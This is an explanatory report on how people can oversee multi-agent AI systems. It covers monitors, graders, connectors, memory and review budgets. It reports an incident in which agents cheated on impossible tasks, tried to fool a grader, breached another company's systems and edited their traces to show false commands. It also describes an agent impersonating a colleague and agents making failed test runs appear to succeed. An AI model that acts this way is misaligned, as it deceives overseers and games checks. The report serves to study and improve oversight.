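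OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. METR could not check the claim because the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

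The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the published version. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the earlier message boards and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope. METR estimates that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main board.

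The incident also weakens the assumption that a trace is a faithful record. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents made the record show a different command or result from the real one. METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique, but it could not rule out subtler cases. For important actions, an overseer should compare the trace with something the agent can't edit. For example, the purchasing manager could ask the pipette maker which orders it received.

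### Safeguards that need checking

People often use a delegated process to check something else, so they may forget to check the process itself. A scheduled job marked "Succeeded" seems to need no attention, and an automated grader seems to show which other components need it. A monitor that sends no alerts is especially easy to trust.

The tests in the OpenAI incident were one grading process that deserved more attention. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer before the incident. These 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, many agents looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way.

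A list of the tasks that no model had solved would have been quick to produce and would have given a reviewer a small set to examine. It would not have proved any of them impossible, since some may just have been very hard.

The agents also misunderstood the grader. They put much of their effort into deceiving a check on how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. A person who looked only at the scores would have missed both the impossible tasks and the attempts to mislead the grader.

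With monitors, the main question is often how much they cover. The share of problems that a monitor catches is

coverage × catch rate

where coverage is the share of problems that occur in runs the monitor reads. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the problems it reads but covers 60 percent of them catches 54 percent overall. Improving the catch rate to 99 percent would raise this to 59 percent, while extending coverage to everything would raise it to 90 percent. An uncovered run produces no alerts, so on the overseer's screen it looks the same as a run without problems.

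Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many of the runs that trained its most advanced models by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful behaviour), but not the tests in which the incident occurred. It has since extended monitoring to all such training and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A rule like this works only if someone classifies each new model correctly and confirms that the monitor is running.

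### When people can't keep up

Oversight saturation occurs when a system produces items for review faster than people can handle them. Reid and colleagues list it among the risks of multi-agent systems in a framework they prepared for the Australian government.

A reviewer who needs ten minutes for each alert can handle six an hour. If each agent triggers one alert every 20 hours, 100 agents produce five alerts an hour and the reviewer keeps up. With 140 agents triggering alerts at the same rate, seven arrive every hour, and the same reviewer has eight waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. With 240 agents, 48 are waiting, which is another full day's work.

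Communication makes this worse, because the meaning of one agent's action may depend on a message from another. The number of possible pairs rises from 15 with six agents to 719,400 with 1,200. Most pairs will never exchange anything, but a reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones will. Spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the OpenAI incident would take a reviewer 194 hours, not counting any time spent on the agents' transcripts.

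METR ran into this problem during its investigation. Three researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which often managed their own subagents and together wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers tried to check this work but had to defer to much of it.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another described a deceptive act by one of the agents without making clear that it was deceptive. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The delegation was still reasonable, since the investigation would have been impossible in six days without it. But it shifted much of the reviewing burden from the transcripts to the analysts' reports.

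System designers can partly choose what happens to alerts that nobody reaches. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If four such alerts arrived together and one person needed ten minutes for each, the fourth would still be unresolved at the deadline and the activity would stop. Overloading the reviewer therefore delays work under this rule, but it lets problems through in a system where work continues until somebody objects.

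### Evidence of neglect and inexpensive checks

The direct evidence that people neglect these parts is fairly narrow. OpenAI did not run its monitors on the tests in question, and its early observation of a message board did not reach the people who needed it. METR's researchers say they could not fully check their AI analysts. Developers in the interviews described earlier said they rarely watched an agent work. These examples come mostly from technology companies, and OpenAI's involved far more agents than an ordinary business would use.

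The failure studies found errors in instructions, subagents' steps and verification. The usual display mostly hides these, which supports a weaker inference that overseers probably miss many of the errors. The studies didn't record which transcripts people opened, but an overseer could test the inference by counting how many subagent transcripts anyone opened last month.

The following checks would each take a few minutes in a system as small as the purchasing example.

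| Part | Cheapest useful check |
|---|---|
| Instructions to a subagent | Read one set next to the buyer's original request |
| Subagent's report | Choose the claim that matters most to the decision and open its source |
| Coordinating model's summary | Search the subagent's report for words such as "probably" and "estimated", and see whether the doubt appears in the recommendation |
| Channels between agents | List the places where more than one agent can write, and open the newest entries |
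| Scheduled job | Compare one night's status with the orders that the maker received |
| Automated grader | List the tasks that always pass or never pass, and read three of them |
| Monitor | Compare the list of yesterday's runs with the list of runs that the monitor read |

Checking the monitor is a good first step, because comparing two lists requires no judgement about what any agent did and can reveal that a whole class of runs is not monitored. The word search is less reliable. In the certificate example, the subagent had already dropped "probably" from its report, so the manager would discover the doubt only by opening the reseller's page and noticing that the maker had never confirmed the claim.

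## Tools and memory

The inventory connector and the memory file can stay in place for months without anything prompting the purchasing manager to look at them, whereas a subagent finishes within minutes and the nightly job shows a new status every morning. No one approved the notes in memory, though someone did approve the connector when the company installed it.

### Four things to review in a connector

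Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for linking AI models to outside tools. A reviewer of such a connector has four different things to look at:

| What to review | Example from the inventory connector |
|---|---|
| The description the model reads | "Use this tool to get current sales figures" |
| The permissions granted | Reading stock levels and placing orders |
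| The results returned | "Pipettes sold last year: 430" |
| Later changes by the supplier | A new optional field for the delivery address |

Connector descriptions are easy to miss because they are written for the model. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) explains that installing a connector adds its descriptions to the model's instructions, and that many programs don't show them to users by default. Users may also wrongly assume that somebody has vetted every connector in the official registry.

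Tools often have more permissions than their task requires, as the inventory connector does. Installation may be the only time anyone decides what a tool can do, since *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that 32 of 41 open-source programs run ordinary tool calls without requiring approval.

### Why nobody looks again

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example of how an update can let a tool do more than its users approved. Desktop Commander, a connector that runs commands on a user's computer, had a tool that accepted a command and a time limit. The next version also let the agent choose which program would interpret the command. Every old request still worked, so anyone who had approved the earlier version got no error message to signal the change.

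Ameur and colleagues examined eight products that use or scan connectors and found that six don't ask for approval again when a tool starts to accept new inputs. They couldn't determine whether the other two do. The code editor VS Code, for example, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same.

The manager has little reason to revisit the decision unprompted, especially after months without trouble. But connectors often change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 connectors in an August 2026 copy of the official MCP registry. Of these, 51.1 percent had changed their description, software package or internet address. In 40.6 percent, the meaning or destination had changed at least once while every identifier stayed the same.

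The second figure is less alarming than it looks because it includes every rewritten description, and 36.4 percent of the connectors had one. Moving to a different host is a more serious change, and 370 connectors (4.2 percent) had done so while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but the protocol did not notify people who had already installed the connectors.

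In another respect the figures are too low, because the registry doesn't record what each tool accepts or does, and so misses changes like Desktop Commander's. The typical connector in the registry has only one star (a user's bookmark) on GitHub, so the connectors that businesses rely on may behave differently. Popular connectors still need review, because the number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of security weaknesses an automated scan found.

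Asking people to approve every change again would soon exhaust them. Ameur and colleagues counted the requests that several rules would have produced over 604 releases of 39 connector packages:

| When to ask again | Requests for changed tools | Total including new tools |
|---|---|---|
| After any change, including to the description | 2,004 | 2,911 |
| After any change to the inputs | 1,197 | 2,104 |
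| When the change might let the agent do more | 645 | 1,552 |
| When old requests stop working | 617 | 1,524 |

The last two rules produce almost the same number of requests but flag different changes. The last one would have accepted, without a request, at least 76 changes that added or widened an input that controls something important, such as where data goes. Most changes of this kind came from two packages, so the sample can't establish how common they are in general. None of the rules detects a change in a tool's behavior if its inputs and description stay the same.

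### A permission at Vercel

According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), the company launched a consumer workspace in June 2025 where AI agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context AI, but its settings appear to have let that choice grant access to its Google Workspace.

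In March 2026, Context AI detected an intruder in its systems, hired investigators and warned one customer. Using information from Vercel, it learned only on 19 April, 19 to 49 days later, that the intruder had probably also taken access tokens and used one to enter Vercel's workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder reached settings some Vercel customers had stored there. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

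The theft itself would have been hard for the employee to notice, but Vercel's administrators could have found the permission before the intrusion. Vercel later told administrators and account owners elsewhere to check whether they had authorised the same app. Its own administrators could have made that check without knowing about the attack, by asking why a tool for making presentations and spreadsheets had such broad access. Neither company's statement gives the date the permission was granted, so it isn't clear whether a time limit would have removed it soon enough.

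An earlier change by a supplier left signs that users could see. In September 2025, a developer published an email connector called postmark-mcp, which Postmark's *Security Alert* describes as an impersonation of its product. Starting with version 1.0.16, the connector secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Users could have seen the new version number and, in their email logs, an unfamiliar recipient.

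Koi, the security company that reported it, wrote that the connector had worked flawlessly for 15 versions and become part of developers' daily routines. But Snyk, another security company, dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, so that record lasted about two days. The package had disappeared from the public download site by 25 September, but copies already installed kept working.

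### Who writes the memories

AI systems save most of the notes in their memory without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved for 80 users. Users had explicitly requested only 84 of them, or 4 percent. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found nearly the same share among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both studies searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they would have missed requests in unusual wording.

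Dash and colleagues also found that 84 percent of the entries were grounded directly in what the user had said. This suggests that most entries were not invented, but the April note would also count as grounded, even though it turned a remark about one order into a general rule. Zaman and Hoque observed a similar change in health information, where ChatGPT recorded passing symptoms as lasting traits.

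There is little evidence on whether users correct such entries. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), interviewees complained about inaccurate memories and unclear rules for creating them, and some did not know they could manage their memories. The 84 explicit requests in the study by Dash and colleagues include requests to forget something, so users rarely made corrections by direct command. However, these counts exclude any entries users deleted in the settings.

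### One note, several decisions

The April note could have the following history. The dates and products are invented, but the 30-day limit on keeping the transcript is the default in Claude Code.

| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | A buyer rejects a slow maker for one urgent order, and the system saves a general ten-day rule | The reason for the rule is missing |
| 22 April | A recommendation for gloves leaves out the cheapest maker | The buyer approves a more expensive one |
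| 23 April | The nightly job starts reordering the gloves | The mistake repeats without a new recommendation |
| 6 May | The system looks back over its work and saves "Buyers prefer makers A and B" | A second note now seems to support the first |
| 10 May | The transcript of the April conversation is deleted | Nobody can look up the original remark |
| Early June | The pipette recommendation leaves out two of five makers | The best pipette is missing |
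| 12 June | The manager finds the April note and deletes it | The May note and the glove orders remain |

At 20 requests a day, the system would have loaded the note 900 times over the 45 working days from 10 April to 12 June. If the rule excluded the best maker in one in 20 requests, 45 recommendations would have been wrong.

Researchers have documented the main steps separately. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traces how wrong answers enter a system's memory and influence later conversations. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the step in the May row, where a faulty rule shapes an agent's work and the agent derives a new rule from that work, so deleting the first rule doesn't remove the second.

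*MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong entries in memory to measure how well they survive. At the end of the dialogues, 80 percent of the altered values were still there. The altered values raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points compared with harmless edits, and 97 percent of the wrong answers cited the altered record. When researchers asked the model to find the fault without telling it that the answer was wrong, it found nothing in two thirds of these cases. The test used one model and 20 scenes, so the figures may not apply to other systems. But they suggest that a citation to memory is poor evidence that an answer is correct, since a wrong entry makes the wrong answer look well supported.

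### Instructions that people write themselves

Programmers also give agents standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, collected 3,387 of these files and studied the recorded changes to 448. Of those 448 files, 40.4 percent had only one recorded change. The typical file had a single maintainer, and people added sections far more often than they removed them.

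The 40.4 percent figure probably overstates neglect, because the change records come from a collection of pull requests by AI agents and omit edits that people made directly. *Agent READMEs* (2025) used the projects' own histories and concluded that developers actively maintain these files.

However, people can edit a file without reviewing it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examined three outdated instructions in real projects. The files were edited 2, 13 and 4 more times after the instructions became wrong, and none of those edits fixed the instructions. The researchers chose these cases because they were outdated, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. The paper cites an earlier study of frequency by Treude and Baltes, which flagged possibly outdated references in 23 percent of 356 projects.

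Mehtiyev and colleagues then had agents fix bugs in 732 runs, with each instruction left outdated, corrected or removed. One instruction named a test folder that had moved. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs, and in 19 of the 40 runs by Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the repair ran no tests. The agents usually ran the command in a way that made it appear to succeed. They noticed the problem within a few steps, found the right folder and fixed the bug in nearly every run, but never corrected the instruction. A reviewer who looked only at the finished repairs would have had no reason to open the instruction file.

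### How a wrong belief lasts through a long run

Something similar happens within a single task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

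They analysed 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems to find out how typical this is. The error usually entered early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through. It was a wrong decision despite adequate information in 42 percent of the runs, an invented fact or result in 26 percent, and a misread or dropped result in 11 percent. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the wrong state and used it again.

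The information needed to correct the error was often available. In 68 of the 95 runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the contradiction but carried on. Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, typically by making a new plan, but no response completely removed the wrong state. Agents usually carried the belief that had caused the trouble into the new plan.

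Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have reached each error:

| Control | Runs in which it would have reached the error |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside system before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% |
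| Human review | 33% |

Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because the fault was usually in a plan or instruction that the agent would have followed again.

These percentages are judgements, since nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. Claude annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet had people annotate a sample for comparison. Human labels for the decisive mistake existed for 88 runs, and in 59 percent of those, Claude placed the start of the failure within one step of that mistake. Every run in the sample failed, so the study can't show how many false alarms an independent judge would raise in successful runs. The tasks ran in test environments without human supervisors, and almost none of the actions affected an outside system. The results therefore describe what agents overlook, and applying them to a purchasing manager is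 a guess.

The researchers also found a failure that no agent had caused. In 25 of the 58 failed runs from one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating model, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels attributed 21 of these failures to an agent other than the coordinating model. The earlier results on tracing errors in hand-built systems used the same collection, so this finding weakens them.

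### Observed or only predicted

| Part | Is neglect by people observed? |
|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Predicted, because many programs hide them |
| Permissions | Observed at Vercel and reported by developers in surveys |
| Tool results | Predicted for people, observed for agents |
| Changes by the supplier | Predicted for people; the missing requests for new approval are observed |
| Memory entries | Reported by some users in interviews, but not counted |
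| Instruction files | Mixed, since people edit many of them but outdated lines survive |

The argument that overseers neglect supplier changes is stronger than the word "predicted" suggests, because people can hardly review a change that nothing alerts them to. A company could collect the missing evidence on whether overseers neglect memory by logging how often anyone opens the memory file.

### Changes, dates, sources and comparisons

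The purchasing manager could start by saving a copy of the memory file and of the connector's descriptions, inputs, permissions and host address. A month later, software can list the differences. Like the investors who overlooked new wording in company reports, the manager is more likely to notice a change when the old and new versions are side by side. The list should put new permissions, hosts and inputs first and reworded descriptions last. Kraishan recommends that the registry publish such comparisons and that a new host require fresh consent.

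Expiry dates bring old entries up for review, including those that have become wrong without being edited and so don't appear in a list of changes. If the April note had come up for review after 30 days, the system would have loaded it about 400 times instead of 900. With 40 notes and a 90-day limit, the manager would review about three a week. Permissions can have expiry dates too, and those that nobody has used since the last review are good candidates for removal.

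The system should send an expired entry to a person rather than just delete it. When Mehtiyev and colleagues removed the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed as many steps as it had with the command in place, because it had to work out how to run the tests. *More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes a stricter approach for rules that an agent has inferred, in which the system keeps the records of past work, derives a rule when a task needs one, and discards the rule afterwards.

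Each entry should also include its source. The April note might then read "Delivery within ten days. Source: buyer's remark about one urgent order, 10 April. Review by 10 May." A reader would see that the rule was too broad. The source should be something outside memory, such as an email or an order, and the system should record when one note is based on another. The manager could then find the May note when deleting the April one.

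To check tool results, the manager can take one important figure from a recommendation and look it up in two other places:

| Recommendation | Connector's answer | Inventory program | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 sold | 430 sold | 430 sold | The agent misreported the result |
| 340 sold | 340 sold | 430 sold | The connector supplied wrong or old data |

The first comparison takes a click. The second requires opening the inventory program, but only the second can reveal a faulty connector. It also protects against a misleading trace, which the OpenAI incident showed can occur.

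## Setting an oversight budget

An oversight budget is a written plan for dividing limited review time among components. The estimates behind it will be rough, but colleagues can question a written estimate more easily than they can question a manager's habit of reading whatever is on the screen.

Suppose the distributor has an American branch that runs a copy of the purchasing system, and the branch manager has six hours a week for review. The dollar figures for the branch are invented.

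### What an hour of review is worth

The budget consists of checks, and one component can have several. Opening the source of the most important claim in each subagent report is a different check from reading every trace in full. For each check, the manager estimates the chance of a serious error in a given week, the loss the company could still avoid if somebody found it, the chance that the check would reveal it, and the hours the check takes. The value of an hour is then

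(chance of error × avoidable loss × chance of detection) / hours

The manager ranks the checks by this value, sets aside some time for random checks, and works down the list until the rest of the time runs out.

The chance of error should describe the component's work before anyone corrects it, because of masking. If the manager has found no errors so far, the estimate still shouldn't be zero. A common rule of thumb is

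(weeks with an error + 1) / (weeks checked + 2)

After eight checked weeks without an error, this gives 1/10, or 10 percent.

The loss should include only what the check can still prevent. If the nightly job orders the wrong gloves at 2 a.m. and the maker ships them at 6 a.m., a manager who reads the trace at 9 a.m. can prevent a repeat but not the first shipment.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of 125 agent actions safe, and the cautious one 45. The reviewers were simulated, but the manager should still write down what counts as a serious error before estimating how often one happens.

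### Six hours at the American branch

| Check | Weekly chance of error | Avoidable loss | Chance of detection | Hours | Loss prevented | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 30% | $4,000 | 50% | 1 | $600 | $600 |
| Memory | 20% | $10,000 | 60% | 2 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Connector changes | 5% | $20,000 | 50% | 1 | $500 | $500 |
| Final outputs | 50% | $2,500 | 40% | 2 | $500 | $250 |
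| Subagent traces, sampled | 40% | $3,000 | 30% | 1.5 | $360 | $240 |
| Nightly job | 10% | $8,000 | 50% | 2 | $400 | $200 |
| Subagent traces, in full | 40% | $3,000 | 50% | 6 | $600 | $100 |

The checks of plans, memory, connector changes and final outputs take six hours and prevent an expected loss of $2,800 a week. The two hours for memory include tracing each new note to its source.

A manager who checks only what is on the screen might instead read the plans twice and the outputs twice. The second reading finds less, because the first already caught the easier errors and the same person tends to miss the same things again. Suppose the first reading of the plans prevents $600 in losses and the second $200, while the two readings of the outputs prevent $500 and $250. The same six hours then prevent $1,550 in losses, or 45 percent less.

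The table can also show whether six hours is enough. If an hour of the manager's time costs the branch $60, the manager should spend time on the sampled traces, which prevents $240 in losses per hour, and on the nightly job, which prevents $200 per hour. Including both would bring the budget to 9.5 hours. Reading the rest of the traces would take another 4.5 hours and prevent only another $240 in losses, or $53 per hour, so the branch should leave them unread.

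Many of the estimates don't need to be accurate. If the chance of an error in memory were 10 percent instead of 20, the check would still be worth $300 an hour and stay in the budget. The $10 difference between checking the final outputs and checking the sampled traces is too small to be meaningful, so the manager could alternate between them.

The nightly job's 10 percent estimate comes from eight weeks without a known error, but those weeks don't count as checked if nobody opened the traces. The rule of thumb would then give 50 percent, and checking the job would be worth $1,000 an hour, more than any other check. That estimate would rest on no evidence, so it would justify opening a few traces but not rearranging the whole budget.

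Adding up the values also overstates the total somewhat, because two checks can find the same error. A bad delivery rule in memory may also be visible in a plan. If the manager checks memory first and deletes the rule, reading the plans will prevent less than $600.

### An hour for random checks

If the ranking uses a mistaken estimate for a component outside the budget, the mistake could last indefinitely because no one reviews that component, as with the unread memory file. Better arithmetic can't correct the estimate, but random checks limit how long the mistake can last.

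Suppose the manager moves one hour a week from the final outputs to random checks, and reads only a random half of the final outputs. This gives up about $250 of prevented loss a week, minus whatever the random checks prevent directly, so the checks cost at most about $13,000 a year. If the nightly job's true chance of error is 50 percent, checking it in place of the final outputs would prevent another $1,500 a week. Discovering that error rate about nine weeks sooner would cover the year's cost.

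The manager should let software make the draw, because people who choose "at random" tend to choose what interests them. The software could pick a component from the full list and then some of that component's records from the past week, with at least half of the draws going to components that have no regular check. It can't pick a component that is missing from the list.

An hour is enough for about 12 short records. If 20 percent of a component's records contain an error that the manager would recognise, the chance of seeing at least one is

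1 − 0.8¹² = 93 percent

If only 2 percent of cases have a problem, a random sample of 12 has a 22 percent chance of including at least one. Random checks therefore find frequent problems quickly but are weak protection against a rare disaster, such as a single enormous order. A spending limit is a better defence against such an order.

### How much work to delegate under supervision

Three recent proposals treat the allocation of oversight as a mathematical problem, and each answers a slightly different question. Azevedo asks how much work of each type a company should delegate under supervision to reach a quality target with the smallest oversight burden. If the system gets a share σ of the work right, the answer is proportional to

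σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

The first factor is larger for work the system does well. The square root is largest at σ = 0.5, where the results are hardest to predict. The product of the two peaks at σ = 0.75.

| Success rate | Allocation relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 30% |

This describes how much work to delegate, not how to schedule review hours. It also ignores that some errors do more damage than others. If the branch used it to rank its checks, connector changes would come last because they go right in 95 percent of weeks, even though an error there does the most damage.

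On review time itself, Azevedo's advice is closer to the branch's table. Limited review time should go to the component where it would most improve the whole system, and to earlier components before later ones. In one simulation, two components relied on a shared source, as components of an AI system do with memory, and both fed a fourth component. Sharing the source barely lowered average quality, but when the source failed, the final component's quality fell by 29 percent.

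Azevedo also derives the smallest share of the work that somebody must review to reach a target:

(target − success rate) / ((1 − success rate) × catch rate)

Suppose 80 percent of the branch's recommendations are right, the target is 90 percent, and the manager catches 40 percent of the errors in the recommendations they read. The manager would have to review 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.40), or 125 percent, of the recommendations, so the branch can't reach the target even by reviewing everything. It needs a better system or a better way of checking. With a catch rate of 70 percent, reviewing 71 percent of the recommendations would be enough.

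The evidence for the proposal is thin. Azevedo tested it only in simulations like those described earlier and on one reconstructed software project. In the simulations, sending uncertain items to the right reviewer first raised quality from 0.545 to 0.579, but Azevedo did not compare this approach with strong alternatives, such as established methods for prioritising software tests. The model also assumes that components fail independently and that reviewers' catch rate stays the same however busy they are.

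### When to review during a task

In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) study when a person should review a long task if they can do so only a few times. In their model, the AI has incomplete information about what the person wants. A review corrects the AI's course, but its work then drifts further from the person's intention with every stage until the next review. Each review also takes longer than the last, because the person has to read the whole draft so far.

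Under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews in the best schedule never shrink as the task goes on. If reading takes almost no effort, the gaps should be nearly equal. If the effort rises steeply with the length of the draft, all the reviews should come at the very start.

Luo and Ding compared six schedules on two kinds of ten-stage task. An AI wrote the section on earlier research for 40 scientific papers and built ten web pages, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. For the papers, reading effort is the number of tokens read. For the web pages, it is the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place.

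| Reviews after stages | Papers: quality | Papers: reading effort | Web pages: quality | Web pages: reading effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Any review was much better than none. For the papers, results from the five schedules with review differed by only about the margin of error. For the web pages, reviewing only near the end gave clearly worse results than reviewing after stages 1, 3 and 6, and required more than twice as much reading.

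The results are weaker evidence for widening the gaps. The most even schedule, with gaps of 2, 3 and 3 stages, also satisfies the rule, and it did better on the web pages than the schedule with gaps of 1, 3 and 5. Language models played the human reviewer in both experiments, so the results can't show how tired or impatient people would respond.

For the purchasing system, the proposal supports reading the plan before the research starts, when there is only a page to read and a mistake hasn't spread. Its case for early reviews is weaker if the manager can view only the changes since the last review, because later reviews then take little more effort than earlier ones. In that case, roughly even spacing is best.

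### When more review makes a system less safe

Turan considers a program that gives each proposed action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to a person. The simulated person catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. Each review beyond that limit lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 percent. With a limit of 25 reviews, for example, the chance falls to 50 percent at the 50th review and 20 percent at the 65th.

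Turan ran this simulation on 125 labelled agent actions, mostly chosen to be difficult.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything was worse in each case, because the harmless requests used up attention that the dangerous ones needed. This result depends on the assumption that reviewers become less reliable, which Turan did not test in people. If the simulated reviewer never tired, sending everything would always be safest. Real reviewers also take breaks, which the simulation leaves out, and make mistakes when fresh. The exact shares are therefore of little use, but the argument is sound if people do get worse as requests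 pile up. The planted command in Anthropic's tester study gives some reason to think they do.

Reviewing the riskiest requests first would keep added harmless ones from tiring the reviewer before the dangerous ones come up. A manager can sort last week's records this way, but usually can't sort live requests, because the agent is waiting for an answer.

### Where the three proposals conflict

Suppose the branch handles 20 requests a day and the manager reviews each three times, early in the task. Luo and Ding's model doesn't rule this out, because it places a fixed number of reviews within one task and doesn't include the other 19 requests. In Azevedo's model, 60 reviews are better than 20 because the catch rate never falls. But in Turan's simulation, a person with a capacity of 25 catches only 30 percent of dangerous actions by the 60th review.

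Azevedo's minimum can exceed the share that Turan finds safest. In Azevedo's example, a component succeeds 55 percent of the time and a reviewer catches 65 percent of errors, so the reviewer must check 85 percent of the work to reach a target of 80 percent. If the reviewer catches a smaller share of errors under that load, the required share of work rises further, and the target may be out of reach.

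The proposals also give different advice about a reliable early step. If plans were right 99 percent of the time, Luo and Ding would still favour an early review, because their model assumes uncertainty grows the same way after every review. Azevedo would send the reviewer wherever the system would improve most, which is unlikely to be the planning step. In the branch's table, lowering the chance of error to 1 percent would cut the value of checking the plans from $600 to $20 an hour, so the manager should drop that check.

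The branch can manage the conflicts by using each proposal only for the question it addresses. It could limit daily reviews, as Turan's simulation suggests, and use the hourly values to decide what to review within that limit. Luo and Ding's result can then help time the checks within a single task. If the manager's detection rate drops late in the day, the table should use the lower rate for those checks.

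### How auditors choose what to examine

Auditors have faced a similar allocation problem for much longer. A corporate group, such as a parent company and its subsidiaries, publishes one set of accounts, and its auditors can't examine every transaction in every part. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets rules for these audits.

Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), the auditor decides what counts as a component, such as a subsidiary, a branch or a function that several businesses share. The auditor then uses professional judgement to choose where to work, based on an understanding of the group and the risk of serious errors in its accounts. This choice may be affected if several subsidiaries use the same information system. Similarly, one check of an AI system's memory can cover every recommendation.

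The revised standard applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2023. It no longer divides components into significant and non-significant, so auditors can't decide how to treat a component by its significance alone. *Auditing groups* (2025), a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes this as one of the most fundamental changes.

Small components matter because their errors add up. The IAASB uses the term aggregation risk for the chance that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed the tolerance for the group's accounts. If that tolerance is $1 million and each of 20 subsidiaries has an undetected error of $60,000, the accounts are off by $1.2 million although no single error looks serious. Auditors therefore set a separate tolerance for each component to keep this risk low. In the purchasing system, an overcharge of $15 on each of 20 requests a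 day would cost $1,500 in a five-day week.

A fixed threshold also lets people who know it hide things below it. In 2003 the SEC, the American stock market regulator, sued HealthSouth, an American healthcare company with about 1,800 facilities. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* alleges that the company knew its outside auditors questioned additions to a facility's fixed assets only above a certain dollar amount. HealthSouth's accountants allegedly kept false additions below that amount and varied them between facilities to avoid suspicion.

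By the autumn of 2002, according to the complaint, HealthSouth had overstated its fixed assets by about $800 million. Spread evenly over all its facilities and the 15 quarters since the start of 1999, that would be only about $30,000 per facility each quarter. The company's founder denied the allegations. The SEC (2007) later announced that he had settled his case for $81 million.

The company's own auditors had a different problem because they had no access to the corporate books. At a House hearing, the former chief internal auditor, Sanders, said that about ten auditors had covered the 1,800 facilities and planned to visit about 100 a year. At that rate, they would reach each facility once every 18 years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Expert Describes Doctoring of Numbers at HealthSouth*, a forensic accountant testified that facilities sent in accurate results and accountants at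 headquarters then altered them. More visits to facilities would therefore have done little good without access to the corporate books.

An AI component's actions can fall below a review threshold without any intent to deceive. The original purchasing system drafts orders above 500 euros for a person to approve. If a maker limits the quantity per order, the nightly job might split a 900-euro purchase into two orders of 450 euros, and nobody would see either. The manager can guard against this by limiting the nightly total as well and including small orders in the random checks. The altered results at HealthSouth are also a reason to keep comparing subagent reports with the coordinating model's summary.

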